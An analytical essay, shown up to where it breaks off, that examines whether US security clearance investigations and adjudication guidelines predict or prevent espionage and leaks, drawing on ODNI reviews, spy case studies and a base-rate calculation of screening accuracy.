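# Whether background investigations predict or prevent unauthorized disclosure

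## How a security clearance is granted and what it is meant to prevent

In a background investigation, investigators gather records, interviews and self-reported history about a person whom a government may trust with secrets. In the United States, officials then decide whether that person may have access, a step called adjudication. A favourable decision gives the person a security clearance, which is a formal finding of eligibility for classified information up to a stated level, most often Secret or Top Secret. The main purpose is to prevent unauthorized disclosure, meaning any release of protected information to someone not entitled to it.

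Some of the best-known disclosures of classified material in recent decades came from people who held clearances: Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst; Edward Snowden and Reality Winner, both contractors at the National Security Agency; and Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Millions of other people hold clearances and, as far as anyone knows, have not disclosed any secrets. Neither fact shows whether the investigations work, because the four cases leave out everyone the process turned away, and the millions might have kept quiet without being investigated. An AI developer would face the same uncertainty if it considered requiring outside experts to hold clearances before showing them confidential safety material.

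### One applicant's way through the process

Suppose a defence contractor wants to put an engineer, Ellen Marsh, on a Top Secret programme. She is 34, owes $30,000 on credit cards after a business failed, smoked cannabis as a student and has parents-in-law abroad. Her employer sponsors her for a clearance because she cannot apply on her own.

An applicant for a security clearance first fills out Standard Form 86, which covers addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health. The form is 136 pages long, according to *State of the Security Clearance Process* (2024), a paper from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The government relies heavily on applicants to answer honestly. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which govern clearance decisions across the executive branch, treat a deliberate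 lie on the form as a serious concern regardless of what it concealed. The stated reason is that lying "may be predictive" of how a person would protect national security.

The investigation comes next. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95 percent of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Investigators compare Marsh's answers with police, court, credit and employment records, and they interview her and people who know her. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014), a handbook for the officials who judge cases, points out that people hide illegal or embarrassing conduct from all but those closest to them. One close witness may therefore outweigh many acquaintances who noticed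 nothing. Witnesses' opinions are of little use without examples. A landlord who calls Marsh irresponsible helps only by adding what she did, such as moving out without notice.

Marsh may start work long before the final decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of workers in all kinds of federal vetting can start without waiting for that decision, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Agencies let them start on partial evidence, such as forms and fingerprint checks that raise no concerns. DCSA (2025) counted about 91,200 interim determinations in fiscal 2025 for cleared contractors alone.

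A full investigation can find problems that applicants hide and the initial checks miss. *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a July 2026 post by Jones on another recruitment site, recounts a 2017 letter from the Defense Security Service about 486 contractor employees who had received a final denial that year. The service had earlier given 165 of them an interim clearance. Of those 165 people, 151 had undisclosed problems that only the completed investigation found. The letter contains no evidence on whether those problems have any bearing on leaking.

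ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that contractors waited 227 days for a final decision on a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for Secret in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, excluding the slowest tenth of cases.

### Adjudication and the whole person

An adjudicator who has probably never met Marsh now reads the file against thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M:

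- **A–E:** Allegiance to the United States; Foreign Influence; Foreign Preference; Sexual Behavior; Personal Conduct
- **F–J:** Financial Considerations; Alcohol Consumption; Drug Involvement and Substance Misuse; Psychological Conditions; Criminal Conduct
- **K–M:** Handling Protected Information; Outside Activities; Use of Information Technology

This version took effect on 8 June 2017, and officials were still applying it in 2026. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00929*, decided in May 2026, administrative judge Foreman (2026) denied a clearance under Guideline F to an applicant who had submitted his questionnaire in September 2024. Jones also treats the 2017 names as current, and warns that one part of the federal regulations still contains titles from 1998.

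Each guideline describes a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. Under Foreign Influence, for example, contact with a relative abroad may disqualify Marsh if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or inducement. The concern weakens if the relationship and the country make it unlikely that she would have to choose between the relative's interests and those of the United States.

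The adjudicator must weigh everything reliable in the file, good and bad, past and present, rather than rely on a score. This is called the whole-person concept. The Security Executive Agent lists nine factors for judging conduct: its seriousness, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, their motive, their exposure to pressure, and how likely they are to do it again. Marsh's cannabis use looks minor by these measures, since she was young and it was long ago. Her debt is recent, and much will depend on why the business failed and whether she is repaying her creditors.

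An applicant's strengths can offset weaknesses. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center lists a sense of social responsibility, self-control and the ability to keep commitments among these strengths, and says that someone who has them may be an acceptable risk despite serious debt or an alcohol problem. But adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security and against the applicant, and concerns under a single guideline may be enough for refusal. Because there are no fixed thresholds, two careful adjudicators could presumably read Marsh's file and disagree.

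The adjudicator may grant eligibility outright, grant it with a warning about future incidents, recommend an exception when a safeguard can manage a known risk, or recommend denial. An applicant who is granted eligibility signs a nondisclosure agreement and comes under continuous vetting, a system of automated record checks that has largely replaced a new investigation every several years.

A cleared employee may read particular classified information only if her work requires it. This condition, called need-to-know, is separate from the clearance. Adjudicators judge the person once for a whole level of secrecy, but somebody has to judge need-to-know again whenever her task or the document changes. If need-to-know is applied loosely, one person who seemed trustworthy has access to a great deal of information that she could disclose.

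### From grounds for exclusion to evidence of character

The thirteen guidelines reflect two presidential orders that took opposite approaches. Executive Order 10450, of 1953, listed factors that cast doubt on a person's fitness for a national security post. If investigators found none of them, the government considered the person fit. Executive Order 12968, of 1995, instead requires evidence that "affirmatively indicates" certain qualities. The applicant must be a US citizen, loyal to the country, honest, trustworthy, reliable and discreet, with a strong character and sound judgment. She must also have no divided loyalties, be free of anything others could use to coerce her, and be willing and able to follow security rules.

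In a study released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in 2016, reviewers who examined the guidelines for the office wrote that an investigator can directly verify only one of these ten qualities, citizenship. They called the qualities abstract constructs that leave wide room for subjective judgment. A passport establishes citizenship, but adjudicators must infer discretion and loyalty from conduct, and the guidelines are meant to define which conduct counts.

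They also noticed that the logic changed less than the wording of the 1995 order suggests. The first common guidelines, published in 1997, added the whole-person concept but still relied mainly on searching for factors that would exclude someone. A 2005 revision kept that structure, and the 2017 text keeps much of it. The Security Executive Agent concedes that there is no positive test for allegiance, only negative indicators. In practice, Marsh shows that she is loyal and discreet largely by having nothing in her file that suggests otherwise, which is close to the method used in 1953.

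Adjudicators are predicting future behavior when they judge an applicant's character from past conduct. To refuse Marsh a clearance because of an unpaid debt, an adjudicator has to believe that people with such debts are more likely than others to mishandle secrets later. Researchers can test whether that is true.

### Leaks, espionage and carelessness

"Mishandle secrets" covers at least three acts. A leak is a deliberate disclosure to the press, the public or an online group. Espionage is passing protected information to a foreign power or its agents. Careless release is unintentional, such as losing a notebook or making a remark to the wrong person. Adjudicators must consider all three. The ODNI reviewers describe the adjudicator's task as estimating how likely someone is to attract foreign intelligence services, disclose information "deliberately or inadvertently", or otherwise compromise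 national security.

A criterion may be relevant to one kind of unauthorized disclosure and hardly relevant to another. Foreign Influence covers divided allegiance and pressure from abroad, which matter for espionage but do little to identify someone who sends a document to an American newspaper from conviction. Debt gives a person a reason to sell secrets, but no comparable reason to publish them for nothing. Alcohol is most clearly connected with carelessness. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center reports that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer arrested for espionage in 1994, got so drunk at a softball game that someone had to drive him home. He left behind a jacket containing his CIA badge and cryptic notes on a classified meeting. His drinking explains this lapse much better than it explains his espionage.

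The thirteen guidelines cover leaks to the public less well than the other harms a clearance is meant to prevent. None of their titles refers to conscience, anger at government policy or the wish to impress friends online. Guideline A comes closest, with a condition about sympathy for people who use illegal means to avenge wrongs by the government, but it is plainly aimed at extremist groups. Handling Protected Information and Use of Information Technology could catch a future leaker who has already broken the rules, though a first-time applicant has usually had no classified material to mishandle. Therefore, even if researchers had evidence that the guidelines predict espionage, it would not show that they predict leaks.

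### How a clearance could lower the risk

Even a poor prediction might leave the government safer, because the process does more than sort applicants. It could reduce disclosure in four ways:

- **Rejection.** Adjudicators refuse people who would otherwise have disclosed something.
- **Discouragement.** People who have something to hide, or who dislike the scrutiny, never apply.
- **Legal obligation.** Those who pass sign agreements and face penalties, which may hold back someone tempted to disclose.
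- **Monitoring.** Cleared people come under checks and reporting duties that may reveal trouble before or soon after it starts.

Only rejecting applicants depends on the adjudicator's ability to tell future offenders from everyone else. The investigation can discourage risky people from applying without that ability, as long as they believe it will find them out, though it may also drive away harmless people who value their privacy. A legal obligation binds Marsh whether or not the adjudicator judged her correctly. Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble as they appear, which is easier than foreseeing them years ahead.

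If cleared people rarely disclose secrets, the cause could be any of the four, or simply that most people, cleared or not, would never do it. The Security Executive Agent holds that no amount of oversight can replace the integrity of the individual, which emphasizes choosing the right people. But the ODNI reviewers thought it unreasonable to expect adjudication to admit only the trustworthy, and considered other layers of security essential. The strongest reason to side with the reviewers comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which reports that most US government employees who spied had no intention of being disloyal when they joined, and turned only after they had their clearances. An initial investigation could at best have found a weakness in such people, because they did not yet plan to spy.

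### How many people hold clearances, and how many are refused

The last public count of clearances across the whole government is in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which lists 4,243,937 people as eligible on 1 October 2019. Of these, 2,949,756 were "in access", meaning an agency had briefed them and given them access to classified information; the others were eligible in case the need arose. GAO gives a broader figure of about 5.4 million for 1 October 2022, which includes people in sensitive positions who may see nothing classified.

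Only Defense Department numbers are available for 2026. ClearanceJobs reads the department's published chart as showing roughly 5.5 million people eligible for access early in the fiscal year, with the number who have access staying between 2.2 and 2.4 million in recent years. The chart omits four intelligence agencies, and the Performance Accountability Council notes that it includes people who have left but keep their eligibility. The number with access is the better guide to how many people could disclose secrets, and on these figures it is somewhere near three million.

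Denials are harder to measure. The latest official figure comes from fiscal 2021, when, as Jones reports, the Defense Department's adjudication facility closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 of them, or 0.22 percent, as denied or revoked. That figure combines refusals of new applicants with removals of existing clearances, and the caseload includes vetting unrelated to secrets, so it isn't a true denial rate. The department denied or revoked more clearances between fiscal 2016 and 2019, roughly 5,657 a year according to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021), but even that is less than 1 percent of the 2021 caseload.

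Some intelligence agencies deny clearances far more often. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which ODNI published rates by named agency, the CIA denied 8.5 percent, the NSA 6.1 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent. The rates differ partly because the FBI may reject an applicant at an earlier suitability review, which it does not count as a clearance denial. ODNI redacted the denial tables in its 2019 edition, and Jones found no later public edition. The underlying data are also poor. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete.

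At least for Defense clearances, nearly everyone whose case reaches a decision passes. This could mean that adjudicators are lenient, but it could equally mean that employers sponsor people likely to succeed and that doubtful candidates stay away or withdraw. There is no published count of the people who never applied.

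## Evidence that the adjudication criteria predict spying or leaking

Debts, arrests and foreign ties help an adjudicator forecast a person's behaviour only if they have predictive validity, meaning that what is known before a decision predicts behaviour after it. The most thorough public attempt to gather the evidence appears to be the ODNI review of the guidelines from 2009 and 2010, released through a freedom of information request.

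Consultants in industrial psychology searched the research literature for the review. They wrote a foundations paper on method, then four papers on groups of related guidelines. ODNI also questioned outside academics, held discussions with security professionals from 17 agencies, and combined the results in a synthesis report. The reviewers examined the 2005 guidelines, but most of their findings should still apply to the 2017 text.

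### The study nobody has published

To test the criteria directly, researchers would score the files of several thousand applicants for debts, arrests, foreign ties and so on, then check years later whether those with worse scores had broken security rules, leaked or spied more often. Jerard Kehoe and colleagues, who wrote the foundations paper in 2009, found no report of such a study. The reviewers who examined the financial guideline for ODNI (2010) likewise found "virtually no direct empirical evidence" on whether it predicts later security behaviour.

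As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study since. In a related draft report for the Software Engineering Institute (2018), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University matched a model of how insiders turn against their employers to the sections of the clearance questionnaire, and counted how often each guideline came up in clearance appeals. But appeal decisions record how judges ruled, not what applicants later did. If judges often rule against people with debts, that shows what judges believe about debt but doesn't test whether they are right.

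Even a well-run study can't show whether people who were refused clearance would have disclosed secrets, because they never received any. If adjudicators turn away everyone with severe debts, the people they clear will differ much less in their debts than the applicants did. Among those cleared, the correlation between debt and disclosure will probably be weak, even if the refusals prevented a great deal of harm. Statisticians call this range restriction. A worthless criterion would also produce a weak correlation, so a researcher who looked only at cleared people could struggle to tell a good criterion from a useless one.

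This is less of an obstacle for the Defense Department, which refuses so few people that it has presumably cleared many whose files contained debts or arrests that adjudicators considered minor or resolved. The department could compare their later records with those of colleagues whose files were clean. The comparison would miss the applicants with the worst problems and those whom employers never sponsored, but it would still be far better evidence than anything in print, and the government already has the files.

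### Three levels of evidence

Without a direct test, the ODNI reviewers sorted the available research by its distance from the question. Taking debt as the example, their levels were:

- **Level 1** links behaviour named in the guidelines to a breach of security. A study showing that spies had more debts than their colleagues belongs here.
- **Level 2** links behaviour named in the guidelines to misconduct that resembles a breach of security. The reviewers' example is a finding that corrupt police officers had more debts than honest ones.
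- **Level 3** links an underlying trait to misconduct that resembles a breach of security. If poor self-control leads people into debt, a study showing that it also leads to theft at work belongs here.

Most of the research on money is at Level 3, where drawing the conclusion from the finding requires two assumptions. The first is that the trait explains the debt, and the second is that someone who steals from an employer resembles someone who betrays a country.

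The reviewers counted misconduct as an analog of a security violation if it happened in an organisation, broke its norms, was intentional, and was directed at a person or body. They did not require a betrayal of trust, because too few jobs carry an obligation comparable to keeping national secrets. The definition therefore includes behaviour very unlike espionage, and some of the research they used counts lateness and absence as misconduct. Because the definition requires intent, none of the analog evidence applies to careless release.

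ODNI's published notes of discussions among academics it consulted include an example of reasoning from analogs going wrong. One participant recalled that the businessman Ross Perot would not employ anyone who had had an affair, on the theory that a person unfaithful to a spouse would be unfaithful to him. Another participant called this being "confident and wrong". Commitment in one part of life does not necessarily imply commitment in another. The same objection applies to predicting how people will handle classified documents from how they handle credit cards, though it does not prove that inference wrong.

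### Spies compared with their colleagues

The best Level 1 evidence is Thompson's 2003 doctoral dissertation. Thompson matched 40 admitted spies with 40 members of the intelligence community who were presumably not spies, pairing them by gender, age, military status, marital status and education. Thompson then looked for factors that might have made a person more vulnerable to espionage or protected against it.

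Thirty-five percent of the spies had an arrest history, against 5 percent of the comparison group. The correlation is .38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The ODNI reviewers classed correlations of .37 or higher as strong. But the estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 80 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from .18, which the reviewers would call weak, to .56.

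The gap in financial issues was about as wide. Thompson defined these as bankruptcy, repossession, foreclosure, payments more than 90 days late, or being sued over money. Nineteen of the 40 spies had at least one, compared with four of the 40 others. These counts give a correlation of about .41.

On their face these are large differences. There are several reasons to discount them.

Thompson selected on the outcome, starting with people known to have spied and working backward to their histories. This is a sensible way to study something rare, and medical researchers often use it. But it shows how many spies had money trouble, while the adjudicator reading Marsh's file needs to know how many people with money trouble go on to spy. Half of Thompson's sample were spies, which makes the correlation much higher than it would be in a real workforce, where spies are very rare.

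Thompson's results also cover only spies who were caught. A spy with chaotic finances and an arrest record may well be careless in espionage too, or may attract attention by suddenly paying off debts, so a disciplined, solvent spy could be more likely to escape. If so, the results partly describe what gets spies caught, and nobody can say how large that part is.

The comparison group is also a problem because its members worked in the intelligence community, so agencies had already screened them for debts and arrests. The spies came from the wider population of Americans caught spying, many of whom, according to ODNI, held no clearance. If Thompson's 40 included some of these people, then part of the gap exists because vetting had removed people with arrests from the comparison group but not from the spies. Screening could also have narrowed the gap, since spies who held clearances had passed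 it too, and people with worse records had been turned away before they could spy. The first effect seems more likely to matter here, because the comparison group's 5 percent arrest rate looks like a result of screening.

Thompson did not measure arrest history in the same way for both groups, so some of the difference between them may come from the method. The information was also self-reported and gathered after the fact. A convicted spy has little left to lose by admitting an old arrest or a missed payment, whereas an intelligence officer might worry about his career. Gathering the information afterwards also makes it harder to tell which events came before the clearance. A foreclosure ten years after an employee received a clearance might help explain why he began selling secrets, but no investigator could have found it when he applied.

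The reviewers knew most of this. They considered Thompson's study the most persuasive available because it was the only one to compare spies with anyone else, but they still concluded that none of the Level 1 studies shows how accurately a person's financial past predicts a security violation. I also find the figures less impressive because 21 of the 40 spies had none of the listed financial problems and 26 had no arrest history.

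### Studies of spies alone

Other researchers have studied larger numbers of spies without a comparison group. In 1992, Stone published an analysis of 100 Americans caught spying between about 1945 and 1989. He tried to record only what an investigator could have known when each person might have applied for a clearance. He found that money was among the most important motives, followed by ideology and disaffection, and that spying for money was moderately related to the kind of financial problems adjudicators look for.

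Stone's results are fragile. He coded every life history himself, and nobody checked his judgments. For each of the ten characteristics he measured, the great majority of spies showed no sign of it. With so many zeros, a few cases can change the correlations substantially, and ODNI warns that the method he used is unstable with such data. The zeros may still be the study's most useful finding, because they mean that an investigator checking for any single characteristic would have found nothing in most of these future spies.

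The largest collection of cases belongs to the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which the Defense Department created in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. The center's first report, in 1992, covered 117 Americans. By the fourth, Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, could describe 209, using published sources. She sorted them by when they began:

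| Began offending | Committed classic espionage | Had money as a motive |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 94% | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 95% | 45% |
| 1990–2015 | 78% | 28% |

Herbig's definition of espionage includes leaks, acting as a foreign agent, breaking export controls and stealing trade secrets, as well as classic espionage, which means passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. Her study includes Manning and Snowden. The change in the last row therefore partly reflects what the authorities chose to treat as espionage, as well as changes in the offenders.

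Of the 67 people in the most recent group, 68 percent received no payment, so the group does not closely resemble someone selling secrets to pay off a debt. Money was the most common motive, but divided loyalties came close behind at 22 percent, and disgruntlement and the wish to please someone nearly tied for third. Sixty percent volunteered, and of those who were recruited, four in ten were recruited by family or friends rather than a foreign intelligence service. Compared with earlier groups, more of them were contractors and more held no security clearance. The guidelines cannot exclude a person who never goes through adjudication, so vetting could not have stopped some of the cases that people cite to justify it.

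Estimates of how often money motivates spies vary considerably with how cases are coded. ODNI cites an earlier analysis by Heuer and Herbig in which money was a motive in 69 percent of cases and apparently the only one in 56 percent, well above any figure in Herbig's later table. A motive is also different from a warning sign, since adjudicators see the credit report but learn the motive, if at all, after an arrest. In Herbig's 2008 report, between 30 and 40 percent of spies in each period acted out of financial need, but only about 12 percent had lived irresponsibly with money and 3 to 5 percent had declared bankruptcy.

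These percentages cannot show that a characteristic predicts espionage, because Herbig has no comparable figures for the spies' cleared colleagues. If 12 percent of spies were irresponsible with money, that would be strong evidence if only 2 percent of their colleagues were, but no evidence if the colleagues' rate was also 12 percent. Herbig also found that recent offenders were usually male and middle-aged, which may reflect who works in national security more than who is likely to spy.

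There is almost no evidence on whether the criteria predict leaks. Stone's cases end in about 1989, and Thompson studied spies. Herbig discusses leakers individually and describes them as a group, but again without comparing them with cleared people who did not leak. The ODNI review contains no comparative study of whether debt, drinking or foreign relatives predict a leak to a newspaper.

### From debts to misconduct at work

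The study closest to a proper forecast looked at ordinary misconduct, not spying or leaking. In 2008, Oppler and colleagues reported on a follow-up of 2,519 federal employees who had completed a government background questionnaire, which ODNI describes in detail. They used two questions from the form: whether the person had been through a bankruptcy, tax lien or debt judgment in the past seven years, and whether any debt was more than 180 days overdue. They checked the answers against agency records of financial misconduct on the job, which included unpaid debts, theft, misuse of government credit cards and taking illegal gifts.

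Of the 469 employees who had reported financial trouble, 147 (31.3 percent) had a misconduct case, compared with 371 (18.1 percent) of the 2,050 who had not reported any. The correlation is .13, which is weak by the reviewers' standard.

This design is an important improvement on Thompson's because the researchers started with the answers on a form and looked for misconduct among everyone who had filled it in. But the outcome is too similar to the predictor. Someone who fell behind on debts before taking a job may do so again afterwards, and the study counts this as misconduct, though it tells us little about whether the person would hand over a document. Even here, where the link should be easiest to find, 371 of the 518 employees with a misconduct case had reported no financial trouble.

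For crime, the review draws on a comparison of 109 police officers who had been disciplined with 109 who had not. Problems in the officers' earlier histories correlated .24 with discipline, at the bottom of the moderate range. Police work is a better analog than most because officers hold a public trust and go through background checks. But the comparison shares Thompson's weakness of starting with people already known to have misbehaved. In its synthesis report, ODNI concludes that past criminal behavior predicts later misconduct at work, but adds that no direct experimental evidence shows how large the effect would be on security violations.

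The finance reviewers found only one other Level 2 source, a study of industrial espionage. In its one relevant case, a Dr. Lee received $160,000 over eight years for passing his employer's secrets to a competitor. The reviewers included the case mainly to show how little predictive evidence there was.

Level 3 has many more studies, and their results are fairly consistent. In a review of 83 studies, Sackett and Devore found that conscientious workers misbehaved less, with an average correlation of −.23. Rose found a correlation of −.29 between impulse control and compulsive buying. Together, these two findings do not establish that compulsive spenders will misbehave at work.

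If impulse control and conscientiousness were the same trait, and that trait were the only connection between overspending and misconduct, the expected correlation between overspending and misconduct would be only about .07, the product of the two separate correlations. Other connections may strengthen or weaken it, and two correlations of this size do not guarantee that the third is even positive. The reviewers had no figure for the further step from misconduct to espionage.

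Evidence about mitigation has the same gap. In the studies the finance reviewers collected, 19 to 34 percent of people who received bankruptcy counselling relapsed, compared with 92 percent of those treated for compulsive gambling. An adjudicator might reasonably think better of Marsh if she had completed counselling, but the figures concern only whether she would get into debt again. The reviewers found no study testing whether people who put their finances in order, or criminals who reform, become less likely to violate security.

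### What turns up in the files

Kehoe and colleagues tabulated the issues from 1,084 background investigations. Financial and criminal issues were common, but there were no allegiance issues. Allegiance is the first guideline in the list and the closest to the idea of treason, yet it could not have affected decisions in these cases because investigators found nothing under it. For the same reason, these data can't be used to test whether allegiance issues predict spying or leaking.

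The finance paper gives a more detailed count from two samples of investigations opened in 2008. In the larger sample, investigators recorded 2,039 issues under Foreign Influence and 846 under Financial Considerations. In the smaller sample, which included admissions from polygraph examinations but no electronic records, finance ranked fourth, behind crime, drugs and foreign influence. Among the issues in that sample rated significant or worse, finance came first with 113, followed by criminal conduct with 95 and personal conduct with 65.

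If poor self-control lies behind debt, crime and drug use, as the Level 3 argument holds, the same people should have issues under several guidelines. Few did in these counts, where at most 12 of the 113 people with important financial issues also had an important issue under any other single guideline. This does not refute the theory, because people with trouble in every part of their lives may not apply or may fail to find a sponsor. But it does suggest that among actual applicants, debt is usually an isolated problem and poor evidence of a generally unreliable character.

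Foreign relatives are the most common issue in the larger sample, and the research behind that concern is mixed. The reviewers thought it was reasonable to look for conflicts between American and foreign attachments, and that attachments rooted in a person's identity were most likely to predict a violation. But they also reported that people can hold several national identities and move between them without feeling the conflict that the guidelines assume. Marsh's affection for her parents-in-law need not weaken her attachment to the United States.

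### Prediction or verdict

Some criteria do not depend on a forecast. A government may refuse to give an embezzler a position of trust because of what the embezzler did, whether or not embezzlers are more likely to leak. The finance reviewers separated such policy judgments from claims that need evidence. They judged that all nine disqualifying conditions in the financial guideline relied at least partly on evidence. Only two also had a basis in policy: deceptive or illegal financial practices, and failing to file tax returns or filing fraudulent ones. The reviewers made these classifications themselves and did not get them from clearance officials.

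Marsh's debt is neither a crime nor a breach of trust, so the only reason to hold it against her is that it might predict disclosure. If the evidence for that is thin, officials cannot argue instead that she deserves to be refused. They can argue that about the embezzler, but then they should not count the refusal as a leak prevented, because a fair judgment of past conduct may not change how many secrets are disclosed.

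The guidelines mix the two partly because of how they came about. One participant in the outside sessions said the guidelines had "worked backward from what can be measured" to the concepts behind them. Investigators can find arrests in court records and missed payments in lenders' records. The same participant said a Defense Department rule against clearing anyone who held a foreign passport arose from particular circumstances and later entered the government-wide guidelines. Surrendering the passport proves little, since the holder can usually get another.

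Other participants wanted to start by asking what leads people to reveal secrets. They suggested looking at how people see themselves, the norms of the group around them, their emotions, what they expect to happen and how easily they would be caught. One thought that people with personal, political or historical grievances were more likely to act. This approach seems better suited to leaks than a list of debts and arrests does. But it is untested, and refusing clearances to people with political grievances would pose an obvious fairness problem.

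Another suggestion was to ask managers which employees they trusted most and least, find the answers about life history that best separated the two groups, and select applicants who resembled the trusted ones. The participant who proposed this was unsure whether it would carry over to security work. It would at least produce a score to check against later behaviour, which whole-person judgments do not. But managers' trust is a doubtful guide to whether someone will spy or leak, because successful spies often had their managers' trust.

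### Why the reviewers called the guidelines sound

The synthesis report from ODNI concluded that the structure and content of the guidelines were sound and needed only some updating and clarification. It also describes a "paucity of Level 1 evidence" and accepts that validation would have to rest on something other than quantitative evidence. The two statements are compatible only because the reviewers allowed three ways of validating a criterion. They looked first for statistics, turned to accumulated professional experience if there were none, and accepted an argument that the connection was self-evident if experience was not enough.

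The experience of the security professionals who took part is limited support for the criteria, because they had little chance to learn whether the criteria predict anything. An adjudicator who refuses an applicant never finds out whether that person would have leaked, and one who approves an applicant almost never hears of a disclosure, whatever was in the file. People can make thousands of decisions under such conditions and grow more confident in their forecasts without making them more accurate. The professionals did know the guidelines well, so their views on unclear wording or unworkable rules deserve weight.

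The review was not really designed to answer the question either. ODNI wanted to identify problems adjudicators had with the guidelines and propose changes, so a criterion that nobody complained about could survive without any evidence in its favour. The reviewers also commissioned no separate literature search for Personal Conduct, which covers lying during the investigation, or for Handling Protected Information, where they thought a search would only show that security infractions are relevant to security. That is understandable, but whether people who break small security rules go on to commit serious breaches is an empirical question, and perhaps the most useful one the reviewers could have asked.

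Several criteria also probably don't meet the reviewers' own standard, which defines an indicator as something whose occurrence "would be highly unlikely" unless the hidden quality were present. In the study by Oppler and colleagues, nearly one in five federal employees reported a serious financial problem. Unless about that many federal employees are untrustworthy, serious financial problems are fairly common among trustworthy people and so don't meet the definition.

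The evidence for the favourable criteria also has a gap. The 1995 executive order asks for positive evidence of reliability and good judgment, but research cited in the finance review shows that good and bad behaviour at work are not opposite ends of one scale. Some causes affect both, and others affect only one. An applicant who has never missed a payment lacks one warning sign, but this is weak evidence that she will protect a secret under pressure.

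"Sound" here means that experienced users and outside experts found the criteria reasonable and saw no need to replace them, not that anyone had measured how well they work. There is some evidence that caught spies had more arrests and financial trouble than their colleagues, weaker evidence that financial trouble is linked to misconduct in general, and hardly any evidence that the criteria predict leaks to the public.

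Even with better evidence, officials would still have to choose which errors to risk. One of the academics told ODNI that an agency that tries to reject fewer acceptable applicants may well admit more unacceptable ones. Adjudicators must resolve doubts against the applicant, so the government has already decided that it would rather reject an acceptable applicant than admit an unacceptable one. The number of harmless people it rejects as a result depends heavily on how rare spies and leakers are among applicants.

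## What rarity does to the accuracy of screening

Three numbers describe how well a rule for refusing clearances separates future offenders from harmless applicants:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true future offenders that the rule flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of people who would never offend that the rule flags.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged people who would in fact offend.

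An adjudicator who finds a warning sign in Marsh's file wants to know the positive predictive value. To work it out she needs the sensitivity, the false-positive rate and also the base rate, which is the share of the population that offends. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, connects them. In words, it divides the number of offenders with the warning sign by the number of all people with the warning sign. In symbols, with *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

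positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When offenders are very rare, this is almost exactly *b* × (*s* / *f*). If a warning sign is seven times as common among offenders as among everyone else, a person who shows it is about seven times as likely as average to be an offender, but that probability is still tiny if the average is tiny.

### An arrest record as a warning sign

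Thompson's small study of caught spies and their colleagues gives two of these numbers for an arrest record, a sensitivity of 35 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Suppose the government has cleared 4 million people, a little below the last public count, and that 50 of them spy or leak in a given year. The assumed figure of 50 is high compared with the number of known cases.

| | Will offend this year | Will not | Total |
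|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest record | 17.5 | 199,998 | 200,015 |
| No arrest record | 32.5 | 3,799,952 | 3,799,985 |
| Everyone | 50 | 3,999,950 | 4,000,000 |

In the table, about 200,000 people have an arrest record, and 17 or 18 of them will offend. That is roughly 1 in 11,400, compared with 1 in 80,000 for cleared people in general. Most offenders don't have an arrest record, and although a third of spies had been arrested, nearly everyone with a record is harmless.

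It might be fairer to judge the adjudicator over a longer period, since she is deciding about a career. If a person with an arrest record holds a clearance for 20 years and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance that they offend at some point rises to about 1 in 570. That is a more serious risk, but nearly all such people would still be harmless.

A better test would help only if it were extraordinarily accurate. If it caught all 50 offenders, it could wrongly flag at most 50 of the other 3,999,950 people, or 1 in 80,000, for at least half of those flagged to be offenders. The false-positive rate for arrests in Thompson's study was 4,000 times as high.

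Thompson's 5 percent probably also makes the screen look more accurate than it is, because agencies had already vetted the comparison group. If 15 percent of ordinary applicants had an arrest record, and 35 percent of spies still did, an arrest would only slightly more than double a person's risk. About 1 in 34,000 people with an arrest record would then offend in a given year.

### How far the answer depends on the number of offenders

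Herbig's collection of 209 Americans covers 69 years, or about three known cases a year. If there were three offenders instead of 50, the same 200,000 people with arrest records would include about one, or 1 in 190,000.

Neither three nor 50 measures how often cleared people disclose secrets. Herbig could not count spies who were never caught or cases that agencies handled quietly. But some of her 209 held no clearance, so three a year overstates the number of known offenders with clearances. An average over seven decades also does not show changes in how many people held clearances.

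Leaks are especially hard to count because reporters protect their sources, and Herbig could include only leakers whose names became public. Someone could reasonably believe that the true number of leaks each year is in the hundreds or thousands.

Most people with an arrest record would be unlikely to offend even if the assumed number of offenders were far too low. If the true number were 5,000 a year, a hundred times the assumed figure, about 1 in 115 people with an arrest record would offend each year. For such a person to be more likely than not to offend, one in eight cleared people, or half a million, would have to spy or leak every year.

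Losing a document or talking too freely is presumably far more common than espionage, so rarity would be less of an obstacle to predicting careless release. But adjudicators would need to know how much more often careless people have debts or arrests than careful people do, and they can't learn that from Thompson's figures, which come from spies.

### Why a poor predictor can still lower the risk

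A low positive predictive value means that most of the people refused are harmless. It doesn't follow that refusing them achieves nothing. The rate of offending among those who remain is:

remaining rate = *b* × (1 − *s*) / (1 − share flagged)

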